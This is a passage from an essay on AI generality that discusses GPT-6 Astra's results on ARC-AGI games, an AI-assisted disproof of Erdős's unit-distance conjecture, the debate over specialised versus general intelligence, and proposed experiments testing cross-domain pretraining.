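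Some models find part of this method without such a harness. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

The model's use of algebra is the most interesting detail for the proposal. A game in which one piece mirrors another has the same form as a reflection in geometry, although neither describes the other, and the model had to recognise this in a game that came without any words. However, people often use algebra to describe movement and games, and the model had read a great deal of their writing. It may have learned from them that algebra is useful for this sort of problem, and only had to recognise the game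 as an example.

### Uneven abilities

The foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It did not declare that GPT-6 Astra had reached this, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. A set of small games with clear goals covers only a few of the skills people can learn.

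Hernández-Orallo's account of generality requires similar success across many tasks. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games, but its progress was uneven. TNW reported that it scored the same as the model it replaced on an overall index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. It invented fewer facts and did better at long professional tasks, but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

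AI has also produced major new results in mathematics. Faisal mentions a proof by Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematics may suit these systems especially well because each step of a proof is either valid or not. The foundation plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### A proof that joins two fields

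In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by connecting two branches of mathematics. The conjecture concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946: how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n.

A finer grid gives more pairs. On a grid of whole numbers, a step of length 5 can go 5 across, 3 across and 4 up, or 4 across and 3 up. There are 12 such steps, counting all directions. Shrinking the grid so that this length becomes 1 puts most points at distance 1 from 12 others, which gives about 6n pairs.

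Longer steps can give more partners, and number theory says how many. The squared length of a step is a sum of two squares. When that sum is 5, there are 8 steps. When it is 5 × 13, there are 16, and when it is 5 × 13 × 17, there are 32. Each additional prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number. But the primes keep getting larger, so the steps soon become very long and need an enormous grid. With this method, Erdős obtained about

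n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that the same would be true of any arrangement.

The OpenAI model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. It replaced the ordinary grid with many-dimensional grids built from larger number systems studied in algebraic number theory, and projected them onto a plane to get the points. In a suitable series of such systems, the same few primes provide more choices as the dimensions increase, so the number of steps grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of points. Number theorists had developed the tools to construct such a series in the 1960s. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

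The proof therefore connects discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and shapes, with algebraic number theory. The link is one of shared form, because a question about distances becomes a question about factorising numbers. Specialists had failed to exploit this link for decades, so it is a better example for the proposal than translation or image captions.

But Erdős's own grid already used number theory, so the model extended a known connection instead of discovering one between unrelated fields. The model could also draw on definitions and theorems that people had already written down in both fields. As with Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, people had supplied the concepts, which the proposal requires a learner to find. The result is good evidence that a system with broad knowledge can make valuable connections between human fields of study. It has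 little bearing on whether a network could find anything similar in raw data from proteins and piano music.

### Is generality the wrong goal?

Some researchers think that even complete success on such tests would not amount to general intelligence, because nothing, including humans, has it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution made humans very good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that people mistake this for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

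Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history. Any good chess program beats him, and such programs are not especially hard to write. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess. Moravec's paradox also supports this view, since chess is easier than walking for computers but harder than walking for people.

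Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis calls brains "extremely general", and both say the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three, and that within a real brain's limits, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

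The reply is also too strong if it is about learning from data alone. Putnam's proof shows that every program for predicting sequences fails on some sequence that a computer can generate. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, then every brain also fails on some such sequence. A person with enough paper can follow any program someone else has written, but so can an ordinary laptop with enough memory.

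The Carlsen example also has a weakness, because it compares how well people and machines play, not how well they learn. AlphaZero became much stronger than Carlsen, but it played far more games against itself than any person could in a lifetime. Carlsen might still be more intelligent than AlphaZero under Chollet's definition, which is based on how much a system learns from limited experience.

Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that generality would be a bad goal even if the word had a clear meaning. They want a definition that is feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they think each of the popular ones fails on one of these counts. Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible because it covers every computable environment. Chollet's isn't consistent because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. OpenAI's isn't possible to assess because it refers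 to most economically valuable work, which would require an endless series of tests.

Their deeper reason is that resources are finite. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each, so a specialist should outperform it on any one of them. They find the same pattern in biology, where a species that can live in many environments is rarely the best suited to any of them, and in markets, where firms that fall short of the required standard disappear. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem.

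Some researchers propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns a new task. They expect progress to come from learning without labels and from world models, which predict how an environment will change.

The theorem is the weakest part of this argument, because real problems are far from a random selection. The argument about resources is stronger, but it depends on tasks having little in common. Suppose a network has 100 units of capacity and each of two tasks needs 60. If the tasks share nothing, the network can't do both well. If both can use the same 30 units, they need only 90 in total.

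How much a system loses by being general therefore depends on how much structure tasks share, which is the proposal's first claim. The evidence from training is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' model for six domains roughly matched the specialists, though it was trained on more problems, while other experiments found clear interference.

The disagreement about goals is smaller than it sounds, because a system that can quickly learn anything important is close to Hassabis's description of general intelligence as learning new knowledge in any domain. Goldfeder and colleagues think the word "general" matters because applying it to humans encourages researchers to copy humans. The word "important" is a bigger problem for the proposal, because somebody has to decide which tasks are important and a learner can't find that out from its data.

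### Why success is hard to attribute

None of the systems in this section followed the proposed route in its pure form. They learned from human writing, then from rewards on tasks that people chose, and often from human judgements of their answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

When such a system succeeds at an unfamiliar game, it could be using structure it found across domains, a strategy people described in its training data, or one it practised during reinforcement learning on similar problems. The score is the same in each case. Removing language from the games controls what the system sees during the test, but not what it learned beforehand. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded from the previous year's results that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what their knowledge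 covered.

Small networks trained without human text give a rough idea of how much that text contributes. ARC Prize describes one, CompressARC, that had no pretraining and learned from each puzzle separately. It solved about 20% to 34% of the original ARC puzzles but only 4% of those in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network only on puzzles and reached 44% on the first version and 7% on the second. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a network with 76 million weights and no earlier training had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, although on a different set of puzzles.

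So a network can learn a fair amount of this kind of reasoning without training on text. But the gap between 35.69% and 95.8% doesn't measure what human text adds, because the networks also differ in size, design and computing power. It doesn't measure cross-domain structure either, because the small networks learned from puzzles that people had designed around a few common concepts, and Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

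### An experiment that would test the route

A fair test would vary the number of domains and keep everything else the same. Researchers could choose nine domains with no language and no common subject, such as proteins, piano music, earthquakes and the brightness of stars, and keep the data as close to raw measurements as possible. They would set one domain aside, train networks of the same size and design on different numbers of the other eight, and measure how much data from the domain they set aside each network needs to reach a given error. Lee and colleagues, among others, did something similar with one non-language domain at a time.

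Each network would get the same total amount of data in its first stage:

| First stage | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| A mixture of eight domains | This is the route itself. |
| Mixtures of two and four domains | The benefit should grow with the number of domains. |
| Each of the eight domains alone | One especially useful domain might explain the whole benefit. |
| The eight-domain mixture with the order of symbols scrambled | The network might gain only from learning which symbols are common. |
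| No first stage | This shows whether any of the others help at all. |

The most important comparison is with networks first trained on a single domain. Suppose that a network with no first stage needs 100 million tokens from the ninth domain, while the single-domain networks need 80 million on average and the best of them needs 50 million. If the network trained on all eight domains needs 48 million, nearly all of its advantage could come from one domain, even though it does much better than the single-domain average. If the eight-domain network instead needed only 20 million, and the number fell steadily as the researchers added domains, the proposal would have passed a serious test.

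Chance could make one of the eight single domains look better than it is, so the researchers should use some training runs to pick the best domain and separate runs to measure it. They should also repeat the experiment with each domain set aside in turn. A failure in small networks would not be decisive, because they are especially prone to interference. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the benefit grows with network size.

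Learning a ninth dataset faster is far from general intelligence. The next step would be to give the same networks new games like those in ARC-AGI-3, reward them only for finishing levels, and compare how much practice they need. They should all have the same memory and tools, because GPT-6 Astra's results show how much those can change a score.

A different experiment could help explain the success of existing systems. Developers could pretrain two copies of a language model, one with the usual mathematical texts and one with an equal amount of other writing in their place. Both would then get the same harness and the same reinforcement learning, without any mathematics problems. If the first copy was much better at the games, its knowledge of mathematics would be contributing to its ability to handle unfamiliar worlds. Testing each copy with and without a memory of its earlier reasoning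 would also show whether that knowledge still mattered when the memory was available.
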